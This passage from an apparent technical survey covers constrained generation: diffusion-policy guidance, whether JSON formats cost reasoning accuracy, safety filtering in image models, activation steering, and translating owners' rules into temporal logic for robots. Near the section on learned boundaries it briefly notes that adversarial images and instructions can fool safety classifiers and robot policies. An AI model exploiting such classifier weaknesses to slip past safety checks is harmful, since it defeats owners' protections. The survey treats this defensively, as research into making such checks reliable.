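Ranking caused no extra collisions because it only chooses among the policy's own plans, but it cannot select a plan that is not in the batch. It did not help a second policy, a transformer whose plans from any one position were nearly identical. Output perturbation raised that policy's collision rate from 16 to 35 per cent. For the diffusion policy, guidance and biased initialisation followed the sketch more closely but caused more collisions. Stochastic sampling followed it most closely without increasing collisions.

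Wang and colleagues explain that plain guidance approximates a sum of two distributions, while stochastic sampling approximates their product. Suppose a robot's policy passes a pillar on the left or the right with probability 0.5 each and never hits it. The user clicks on the pillar, slightly left of centre, and the software treats the click as a preference of 0.3 for the left, 0.6 for the pillar and 0.1 for the right. Averaging the two distributions gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the robot hits the pillar in 30 per cent of runs. Multiplying and rescaling them gives 0.75, 0 and 0.25, so the robot never hits the pillar and usually takes the side nearer the click. This product, $p\,e^{-\xi}$, is the soft target with $\xi$ as the cost.

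The word "sum" describes the samples better than the mechanism, because adding the two gradients at noise level $t$ gives the gradient of the log of a product, $\nabla \log p_t - \nabla \xi = \nabla \log (p_t\,e^{-\xi})$. An ordinary denoising step turns samples of $p_t$ into samples of the next, less noisy $p$, but it does not turn samples of one product into samples of the next. The errors add up, and samples can end up between the user's point and the routes the policy learned. Stochastic sampling reduces these errors by predicting the clean plan, adding noise back to the same level and repeating, so that the sample's distribution gets close to the product before the noise level falls. In the maze it took four such steps per noise level, and the researchers list the amount of computation sampling requires as a limitation.

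Two further tests used robot arms. In a simulation, a policy had learned to pick up and stack four blocks in any order, and the user sketched the next move in virtual reality. In a physical toy kitchen, a policy had learned to put a bowl in a microwave or a sink, from 60 demonstrations of each. The user watched it begin one of these skills at random, then tried to switch it to the other by clicking on a point or pushing the arm. The table shows, as percentages of attempts, how often the robot did what the user wanted, how often it completed a valid movement, and how often it did both.

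| Test | Method | Followed the user | Completed the movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Post-hoc ranking | 33 | 100 | 33 |
| Blocks | Guided diffusion, off for the second half | 83 | 84 | 67 |
| Blocks | Guided diffusion throughout | 86 | 15 | 15 |
| Kitchen | Random sampling | 38 | 90 | 34 |
| Kitchen | Guided diffusion, weak | 37 | 82 | 32 |
| Kitchen | Stochastic sampling | 71 | 73 | 55 |
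| Kitchen | Pushing the arm | 89 | 37 | 30 |

In the block results, the joint rate was at its lowest possible value in one case and its highest in another. With separate rates of 83 and 84 per cent, the joint rate could be anywhere from 67 to 83 per cent, and it was 67. With rates of 86 and 15 per cent, it could be from 1 to 15 per cent, and it was 15.

Within each test, methods that followed the user much more often also completed fewer movements. Pushing the arm gave users the skill they wanted 89 per cent of the time, but its joint rate of compliance and completion was lower than that of random sampling. On a real robot, stochastic sampling raised the joint rate from 34 to 55 per cent, but failed movements also rose from 10 to 27 per cent, although the method had appeared to cause no extra failures in the maze.

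Switching guidance off halfway through denoising lowered obedience by 3 points and raised joint success by 52 points. That works for a preference about which block to pick up, but with a forbidden region, the unguided second half could move the plan back into the region. The study also tested each method at only one or two strengths, so part of the difference between methods in the kitchen may come from the choice of settings.

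### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Requiring a model to answer in JSON can lower its accuracy, even though any answer can be written in JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain-language answers with answers given under instructions to use a format, and with JSON mode, in which the provider's software forces the output to be valid JSON. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, asking for JSON with a prescribed schema (a list of the required fields) lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76.0 to 49.3 per cent and Llama 3 8B's from 75.1 to 48.9, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89 per cent. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

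The study's data suggest that the format itself did not always cause the drop in accuracy. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5 to 23.4 per cent, but about 60 per cent of its JSON replies there had parsing errors. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with a grammar-enforced schema. It scored 91.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 87.2 with format instructions alone and 94.6 in plain language. Enforcing the schema also produced higher scores than instructions alone on the other two reasoning tasks.

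The best-known reply is Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 by .txt, a company that sells structured generation. Kurt attributed the Llama 3 8B results to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second language model to extract the answers. The blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* summarises this rebuttal and calls it "very compelling", but still concludes, as its title indicates, that structured outputs can reduce performance. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the misplaced answers in the original data support part of Kurt's criticism.

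*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. It tested models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, asking for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without a mask to enforce the format. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5 per cent without a format, 57.3 when the prompt asked for one and 55.7 when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

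The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even in invalid outputs, so these figures do not show how many outputs were both correct and valid. If correctness and validity were independent, that share would be about 32 per cent without the mask and about 51 per cent with it. A program that can read only valid JSON would benefit greatly from the mask despite the small loss of accuracy.

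Asking for a format seems to do harm partly by changing how much the model writes. About 71 per cent of the formatted replies were shorter than the unrestricted ones, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. There is also a theoretical reason to leave room for reasoning, since each reasoning token gives the model another pass through its network. Lee's group cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model with no reasoning tokens, held to a grammar with finitely many outputs, can solve only the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve.

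The remedy is to let the model reason freely before the constrained part begins. In one version, the model answers in ordinary language in a first call and puts the answer into the required format in a second. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. For writing tasks in LaTeX, using two calls recovered part of the lost quality, but the scratchpad did not reliably help.

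Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra, instead of calculating. A JSON mask caused no similar loss, and the older GPT-5 nano performed well with the same XML mask, so the researchers suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training in structured output covered mainly JSON.

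*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict the result for Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on 100 hard competition problems fell from 88.7 per cent to 52.5 per cent with JSON. But the format instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required many fields, and a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 per cent of the replies. With 8,192 tokens, Haiku reached 84.0 per cent. With a short schema that had a single reasoning field, it did slightly better than with no format. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points with the long schema, even though none of its replies hit the limit, and less than one point with the short schema. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered about 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o mini's.

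Fan concludes that a format does little harm to performance when a model has capacity to spare. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores support this, at 89.3 per cent without JSON and 88.7 with it. In two later runs with the long schema, however, Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 per cent. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but the low scores still weaken the evidence that strong models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on another set of competition problems, a net loss of 7 problems out of 133, which is too few to rule out chance.

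Asking for a format can lower accuracy, as Tam's group found, but the reply correctly argued that much of the loss is avoidable. A short schema, enough tokens and reasoning before the answer remove most of it, and Lee and colleagues show that the mask usually adds little further loss. They also warn against applying this result to masks that restrict content. In the PyTorch example, masking out `matrix_rank` changed which function the model called, and more room for reasoning in the output format would not have corrected the token probabilities.

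### Harmless content in images

If a prompt asks for a woman in lingerie reading in a bedroom and the owner forbids the lingerie, the ideal result still shows a woman reading in a bedroom. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) show an example in which several safeguards suppressed the unsafe content but also damaged the bedroom. They attribute such losses to entanglement, meaning that the network represents harmful and harmless concepts in overlapping ways. If the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of length 1 away from one also moves the image 0.3 away from the other.

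The experiment measures the damage by running Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and FID compares the generated pictures with real ones. The table includes four strengths of SLD, the guidance method whose push varies with the sample.

| Method | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
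|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 31.28 | 25.22 |
| SLD, weak | 31.23 | 26.68 |
| SLD, medium | 29.92 | 32.75 |
| SLD, strong | 29.91 | 33.01 |
| SLD, maximum | 29.10 | 36.46 |
| SafePatch | 31.46 | 24.90 |

Weak guidance did very little damage, and most of the damage appeared between the weak and medium settings. A user would also need to know the share of unsafe images at each strength, but Meng and colleagues give only one such figure for SLD. It produced unsafe images for 12 per cent of a set of risky prompts, against 27 per cent for the unrestricted model. A user therefore cannot tell from these results whether the weak setting would have been safe enough.

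SafePatch, the group's own method, produced unsafe images for 7 per cent of the risky prompts with no measurable loss on harmless ones. It is a trained copy of part of the network that runs beside the frozen original and adds a correction to each denoising step. Some training examples pair an unsafe prompt with a safe image that keeps everything else the prompt describes, while separate harmless examples train it not to alter ordinary images. Its results depend on this extra training, which the guidance methods avoid.

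COCO captions contain nothing to remove, so these scores measure harm to unrelated requests, not how much of the bedroom scene remains when the lingerie is removed. SafePatch's training data could help measure that, because they pair each unsafe prompt with a safe version in which a language model changed only the offending phrases. A test could count the pictures that are both safe and a good match for the safe version, which would give a joint rate for images. A blank picture would pass the safety check but fail the joint test. The four picture labels that Kil's group proposed are a coarser way to do the same.

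### How the cost grows with steering strength

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that activation steering improves the intended behaviour linearly with the strength of the steering vector, while helpfulness falls only quadratically. If so, a weak steering vector gives a useful improvement with almost no loss of helpfulness.

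Let $a$ be the strength and $B$ the probability of a wanted answer minus that of an unwanted one. The theory makes two assumptions about the gain. The change in the network's last hidden state must have length $\lambda a$, and its direction must separate wanted from unwanted answers by a margin of at least $\Delta$. Steering then raises the logit of every wanted answer by at least $\Delta\lambda a$ more than that of any unwanted one, which multiplies the odds of a wanted answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda a}$. In terms of $B$,

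$$B(a) \ge \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12 \Delta\lambda a + \operatorname{artanh} B(0)\right).$$

The paper omits the factor of one half from the theorem's statement but includes it in the proof, and the curve has the same shape either way. With $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and a model that starts at $B = -0.5$, the bound rises to $-0.05$, 0.42, 0.74 and 0.90 at strengths of 1 to 4. It grows roughly linearly at first and then levels off. A model that starts very close to $-1$ barely improves until the strength is large.

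The theory of how steering reduces accuracy assumes that the question is unrelated to the steered behaviour, so steering adds random noise to the logits of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.8. If steering shifts the difference between the logits by 0.5 up or down with equal chance, that probability becomes 0.868 or 0.708. The average is 0.788, a loss of 1.2 points. A shift of 1 lowers the average by 4.4 points, nearly four times as much. The gains and losses mostly cancel, and the remaining loss grows with the square of the shift.

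This makes a quadratic cost plausible, but the theorem does not prove that weak steering is cheap. It gives an *upper* bound on the probability of a correct answer,

$$P(a) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac12(\lambda\sigma\beta a)^2\right)},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability without steering, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\epsilon$ is the probability of the less likely tokens that the noise assumption leaves out, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question. An upper bound guarantees a minimum amount of harm, so the true loss could be much larger. The bound also starts above $P_0$, because $\alpha$ is at most 0.5 in the paper's results. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda\sigma\beta = 0.5$, it drops below $P_0$ only at a strength of about 3.1. Below that, the theorem is compatible with no loss or with a severe one.

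The evidence that weak steering does little damage to the model's other abilities is therefore experimental. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B and its chat version towards or away from harmful and racist replies. The behaviour followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell roughly as a parabola as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse each behaviour with what they regard as a tolerable loss of accuracy. The fitted values of $\Delta\lambda$ were 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements gave 0.1 to 0.4, so the theory matches the curve's shape better than its scale. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the paper also reports results for Llama 3.1 8B.

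The noise assumption fails when the rest of the instruction is close to the forbidden region. If an owner steers a model away from violence and a student asks about a battle, the steering may lower the correct answer's logit every time. In the two-answer example, a consistent shift of 0.5 lowers the probability of the correct answer by 9.2 percentage points, instead of 1.2 under the noise assumption, and for small shifts the loss grows linearly. Testing a steering method only on unrelated questions can therefore greatly understate the loss for people whose work touches the forbidden subject.

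### What decides the cost

How much a restriction lowers success on the rest of the instruction depends mainly on how far the allowed set lies from what the model would have done anyway, and on how well the model performs within that set. If the unrestricted model complies with probability $Z$ and both complies and succeeds with probability $J$, the conditional target succeeds with probability $J/Z$. Suppose the household robot delivers the cup in 95 per cent of runs through the bedroom, 90 per cent along the corridor and 60 per cent over the balcony. With its usual route preferences, it succeeds in 90 per cent of runs overall. If the bedroom is forbidden, $J = 0.33$ and $Z = 0.4$, so exact sampling succeeds in 82.5 per cent. The rule itself causes this 7.5-point drop, because the remaining routes are harder for this robot. A method that scores below 82.5 per cent adds a further loss of its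 own, while one that always chose the corridor would reach 90 per cent.

The lower limit on the joint rate also limits how much compliance can reduce success on the rest of the instruction. If the unrestricted model succeeds with probability $s$, the conditional target succeeds with probability at least $(s+Z-1)/Z$. For $s = 0.9$, this lower bound is 89.8 per cent when the unrestricted model complies 98 per cent of the time, 75 per cent when it complies 40 per cent of the time, and zero when it complies 10 per cent of the time. Under exact sampling, a rule that the model nearly always follows can therefore reduce success only slightly, while a rule it rarely follows may, but need not, reduce it to zero. In the tests of the KNOWS filter with fixed obstacles, only 17.7 per cent of the unfiltered runs avoided a collision, but about 89 per cent of those also completed the task. Those runs probably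 had easier layouts than average, so the 89 per cent figure is optimistic for the rest.

Distance alone does not determine how much task success a model loses when it never complies by chance. In the laptop experiment, no unmodified policy satisfied the rule, so $J/Z$ was undefined for all of them. But SPOC lost far more task success than FLaRe under the same rule.

When $Z$ is large enough to measure, an engineer can estimate $J/Z$ from ordinary runs before choosing an enforcement method. If the ratio is low, a more faithful sampler will not help much, and the model needs a better prompt or more training on the allowed ways of doing the task. If the ratio is high but the restricted system still performs badly on the same tasks, the enforcement method is probably the cause.

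## Whether the forbidden region can be specified correctly

Every guarantee for a restricted generator applies to the forbidden region as specified, which may not be the region that was intended. Suppose the owner of the household robot marks the bedroom on a map with a rectangle that extends half a metre into the corridor and misses the alcove where the baby's cot stands. A filter that perfectly enforces this rectangle may leave the corridor too narrow for the robot to use, and the robot can still drive up to the cot.

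A forbidden region can be *too wide* in some places, where it blocks outputs the owner would allow, and *too narrow* in others, where it lets through outputs the owner wanted to forbid. The rectangle has both faults. The compliance rate doesn't detect either fault because it only counts entries into the region as written. A region that is too wide often shows up as lower task success, but one that is too narrow can go unnoticed until somebody looks at the outputs.

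### Good programs that a checker rejects

Program code is convenient for measuring the first error because a compiler independently checks what a mask should have allowed. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of programs, which it calls languages. The model language contains the programs the model is likely to write, the target language contains those the user wants, and the constrained language contains those the checker permits. A checker is *incomplete* if it rejects programs in the target language, which makes the forbidden region too wide. It is *unsound* if it accepts programs outside the target language, which makes the region too narrow.

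Their first experiment used the type checker from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The checker covers most of TypeScript but not imports, user-defined types, type inference or forward references (calls to functions defined later in the program). Six models wrote programs for the 159 HumanEval tasks, ten times each at three temperatures (a setting for how random the sampling is). A run ended after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests at the lowest temperature, 0.1.

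| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 |

Unconstrained decoding did better at every temperature, and also on the 390 MBPP tasks, which the group gave to the weakest and strongest models. All the differences were statistically significant except two at the highest temperature. For Qwen, the constraint even lowered the share of programs that compiled, from 98.1 to 90.9 per cent, partly because some runs reached a limit before the program was complete. These were 3.5 per cent of Qwen's constrained runs, so they can explain at most 3.5 of the 10 percentage points it lost in correctness.

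Another failure occurred in a task that asks for a program to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without a constraint, a model wrote a loop that calls `isPalindrome` and defined that function below the loop, which TypeScript allows. With the constraint, the checker had not yet processed the definition at the point of the call. It accepted `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts that way, and then rejected `Palindrome`. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number, so the program compiles but counts the wrong thing. The model also wrote a helper called `isN` that nothing calls. In other cases, it repeated the same tokens until it reached a limit.

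As with `matrix_power`, the mask shifts the rejected token's probability to an unlikely token. If the model gave `NaN` a probability of 0.005 after `is`, it now has to continue from text it would have written once in 200 attempts. Its training data contained few programs like that, so its next predictions are less reliable and may lead to another token that the checker rejects.

The mask was right to forbid the model's first choice in the `matrix_power` example, but it is wrong to do so here. A sampler that follows the conditional target would help in both cases. Here, it could favour programs that define the palindrome function first, which the checker accepts. But no sampler can return the model's first choice, because the checker forbids it.

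Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how probable each finished program was under the unmasked model. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22 per cent of tasks and more probable on 2 per cent. The probabilities did not differ on tasks that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without the constraint. The group also collected 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint and that compiled. The checker rejected 982 of them (23 per cent), which directly measures how much compilable code the forbidden region wrongly covered.

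Training the model to write programs that the checker accepts recovered part of the loss. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent it reached without the constraint. The gap between constrained and unconstrained scores nearly closed for Gemma 2 2B, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 per cent. The training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

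### A complete checker, and one missing space

The group tested a complete checker on TOML, a configuration file format with a grammar simple enough for a checker to accept every valid file. They then deliberately made the checker incomplete by forbidding one feature at a time. None of these bans limits what data a file can hold. The table gives the percentage of 100 tasks, averaged over ten runs, in which the output matched the reference exactly. Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B is the seventh and newest model in the study.

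| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar raised the number of exact matches by 54 per cent for the 2B model and by 2.5 per cent for the 32B model. The 80B model gained nothing because it hardly ever makes syntax errors. Forbidding the space before the equals sign cut the 80B model's exact matches by 97 per cent, and nearly all of its runs then hit a limit, usually the 60-second time limit. It had already hit the time limit in 8.3 per cent of runs without any constraint, so a longer time limit might have made the drop smaller.

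Bans on comments and dotted keys did no harm, probably because the models seldom needed either. Banning all optional spaces permits fewer files than banning only the one before the equals sign, yet two of the three models did better under the stricter ban. Biagiola and colleagues propose to measure alignment as the number of programs in all three languages divided by the number in at least one. By that measure the stricter ban should have done more harm, so the size of the overlap predicts the damage poorly. The two models may have done better because `a=1` is a familiar style, while people rarely write `a= 1`, which the milder ban can lead to.

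The complete grammar also forbade slightly too little. It accepted files that define the same key twice, which TOML does not allow, and this caused 66 of the 32B model's 102 invalid files. The constraint still helped overall. The group nevertheless advises designers who must choose between forbidding too much and forbidding too little to build a sound checker and accept that it will reject some good programs, since the purpose of a constraint is to provide a guarantee. That advice is debatable for code, because a compiler will catch a bad program later, but a good program blocked by the mask is lost. The advice is better suited to keeping a robot out of a bedroom, because no later check catches the robot once it has passed the door.

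### Learned boundaries that let bad samples through

Violent pictures have no exact definition like the one a compiler provides for valid programs, so engineers often train a network to recognise them. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this with their tightening tube, which ensures that the finished sample satisfies $h \ge 0$. In their successful experiments, $h$ was a formula, such as a limit on how far a pixel's colour may differ from a reference. For constraints on an image's meaning, they used neural classifiers and CLIP's scores for how well a picture matches a text.

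These attempts failed several times. The classifiers sometimes gave high confidence to unsafe samples, which then satisfied the barrier condition from the start, so the filter never acted. The group gives no failure rates because the experiments were preliminary, but it concludes that the formal guarantee can hold while the intended property fails.

Let $h$ be a classifier's safety score minus 0.5. An unsafe image with a score of 0.9 has $h = 0.4$, so it lies inside the allowed set and the theorem holds even though the image is unsafe. Raising the required score to 0.95 would exclude this image, but also every safe image with a score of 0.9. If some unsafe images score higher than most safe ones, any threshold that excludes those unsafe images also excludes most safe ones.

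A learned barrier can also fail when the filter does act. The filter moves the sample in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest, but small pixel changes may raise the score while leaving the violence in the picture. The correction can then unintentionally exploit the classifier's mistakes. Attackers can also defeat learned boundaries deliberately with adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on robot policies through both images and instructions.

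### Rules stated in ordinary language

Most owners will state a rule in words, and software then has to translate it into something that a filter or a mask can use. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the example of a robot that has to go to street 5 and keep out of parking lot 2 throughout. As a formula, with $F$ for "eventually" and $G$ for "always" as before, this becomes

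$$F(\text{street 5}) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg(\text{parking lot 2}).$$

Their translator uses a small classifier to determine from the instruction whether the robot should visit a place, which place to visit, whether it should avoid a place, and which place to avoid. A fixed program then assembles the formula from these results instead of generating it token by token, so the formula is always well formed. The translator is small enough to run on the robot.

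A well-formed formula can still mean something else. Schön and colleagues call a translator *complete* if it can express every rule that users may intend. A list of questions that covers only visits and places to avoid is incomplete in this sense. It cannot express a rule that applies only at certain times, for example that each visit to street 5 closes parking lot 2 to the robot until it gets to house 4. The closest it can get is to forbid the parking lot at all times, which is too wide, or to drop the restriction, which is too narrow. For such nested rules the group built a second translator, which chooses the formula's symbols level by level and produces

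$$G\big(\text{street 5} \to (\neg\,\text{parking lot 2}\;\; U\;\; \text{house 4})\big).$$

Even this formula may not be what the speaker meant, because $U$, the ordinary "until", also requires the robot to reach house 4 at some point. If the speaker only wanted to keep the robot out of the parking lot, the formula needs the weak "until", which the Safety Chip used for its rule about the coffee machine.

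Sometimes the sentence itself has two meanings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that a translator that ignores such ambiguity may produce a formula that misses the intended requirement. Suppose the owner says, "Stay out of the bedroom and the study while the baby is asleep." The condition may apply to both rooms or only to the study:

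$$G\big(\text{asleep} \to \neg\,\text{bedroom} \wedge \neg\,\text{study}\big) \quad\text{or}\quad G\,\neg\,\text{bedroom} \;\wedge\; G\big(\text{asleep} \to \neg\,\text{study}\big).$$

The formulas give different results for the bedroom when the baby is awake. If the software picks the wrong formula, the forbidden region is too narrow or too wide, depending on what the owner meant. Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work without asking the user for clarification. This suits a robot that has to react quickly, but the software has to guess in such cases.

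### Regions found by a camera

A correct formula still needs someone or something to say where the bedroom is. Owners also forbid areas that appear on no map, such as a wet patch on the floor. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a wheeled robot that locates such areas itself. A person tells it to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape, and the software proceeds as follows:

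1. An object detector that accepts free text, OWLv2, draws a box around the described area in the camera image.
2. Depth measurements convert the box into an area on the floor, and the software adds this area to the forbidden region.
3. The software computes every state from which the robot could no longer avoid the region, given its speed, its turning rate and some disturbance. These are the dead ends.
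4. A filter leaves the planner alone until the robot is about to enter one of these states, then takes over with the safest available action.

On the physical robot, a planner given only the solid obstacles drove through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. A planner that was given the taped area but had no filter collided with an obstacle. With the filter, the robot avoided both the tape and the obstacles and reached its goal in 26.2 seconds. These results seem to come from one run of each method, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

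The simulated tests give more information about the region itself, because the true region is known in simulation. In a living room with an exercise corner, the researchers described the same area in four ways and divided the size of each inferred region by that of the real one. The precise phrase "floor mat and weights" gave a ratio of 0.83, and the vague "exercise station" gave 4.04. The smaller region therefore left at least 17 per cent of the real area open. Even if the larger region covered the whole real area, at least three quarters of what it forbade was floor that the robot should have been free to use.

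Both errors can be present even when the ratio is close to 1. In a second scene, with an expensive rug in a hallway, the ratio was close to 1 for all four descriptions, but the overlap with the real area was fairly low. Santos and colleagues measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If the regions are equal in size and the overlap is 0.5, a third of the rug stays open and a third of the forbidden area is bare floor. The group attributes the low overlap to deliberately ignoring distant parts of the scene, and found that this had little effect on the robot, which mainly needs to know what is nearby.

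The instruction also has to come early enough. Recomputing the dead ends took about 3 seconds in one test. When the researchers gave the instruction 12 seconds into the run, the robot was too close to the forbidden region to avoid entering it, and the filter could only get it out as fast as possible.

### What people can check before use

An expert who reads logic can compare the formula with the instruction, but a household has no such expert at hand. In *T3 Planner* (2025), a motion planner that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for the translation, annotators trained in formal methods check the syntax and meaning of each formula. The Safety Chip lost its perfect safety score when nobody reviewed its formulas.

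*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the review. Its software translates the formula back into English, and a language model rates how well the English version agrees with the original instruction. The software also translates the instruction into a formula several times and counts how many of the formulas are equivalent. It converts these results into two suspicion scores and averages them. For example, an agreement of 0.9 and 8 equivalent formulas out of 10 give scores of 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The software uses the formula only if the average is at or below a threshold, and otherwise does not act.

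The threshold comes from $n$ earlier translations that people have marked as right or wrong. If $e$ is the number of wrong ones that a given threshold would accept, the software chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{e+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the software may accept up to nine wrong translations among them. With fewer than 19 examples, even accepting no wrong translations is not enough to meet the bound, so the software rejects everything. By the theorem, the probability that a new instruction leads to an accepted but wrong formula is at most $\alpha$, on average over the choice of examples. The theorem assumes that new instructions resemble the earlier ones, so a separate test is meant to screen out unusual instructions before translation.

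This 5 per cent bound applies to all instructions, including those the software declines, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. If the software accepts only a fifth of the instructions, up to a quarter of the accepted formulas can be wrong. How many it accepts depends on how well the score separates right formulas from wrong ones. For a translator that errs 20 per cent of the time, a score that separated them perfectly would allow the software to accept 85 per cent of the formulas, and a score that didn't separate them at all would allow 25 per cent. On signal temporal logic with GPT-5.2 as the translator, each of the two signals alone gave a wrong formula a higher score than a right one only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a logic for spatial relations, with a different translator, the figure was about 87 per cent.

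Translating back into English also cannot resolve an ambiguous sentence, since the English version may be ambiguous in the same way, but asking the owner about a concrete case can. For the rule about the sleeping baby, software can compare the two formulas, find a situation that one permits and the other forbids, and ask the owner whether the robot may enter the bedroom when the baby is awake. For a region found by a camera, the robot can show the marked area on a picture of the room before it moves, so that an owner who can't read a formula can still notice if the area covers most of the living room.

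A mask or a classifier has to be tested on many outputs. Engineers can test whether the forbidden region is too wide by passing good outputs through the checker and counting the rejections, as Biagiola and colleagues did with programs that compiled. It is harder to test whether the region is too narrow, because a collection of known bad outputs contains only the kinds that somebody thought of. People can instead label a random sample of the outputs that the checker accepts. If they find no bad outputs in a sample of 300, the true share of bad outputs among those accepted is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, provided that later requests resemble the ones that produced the sample.
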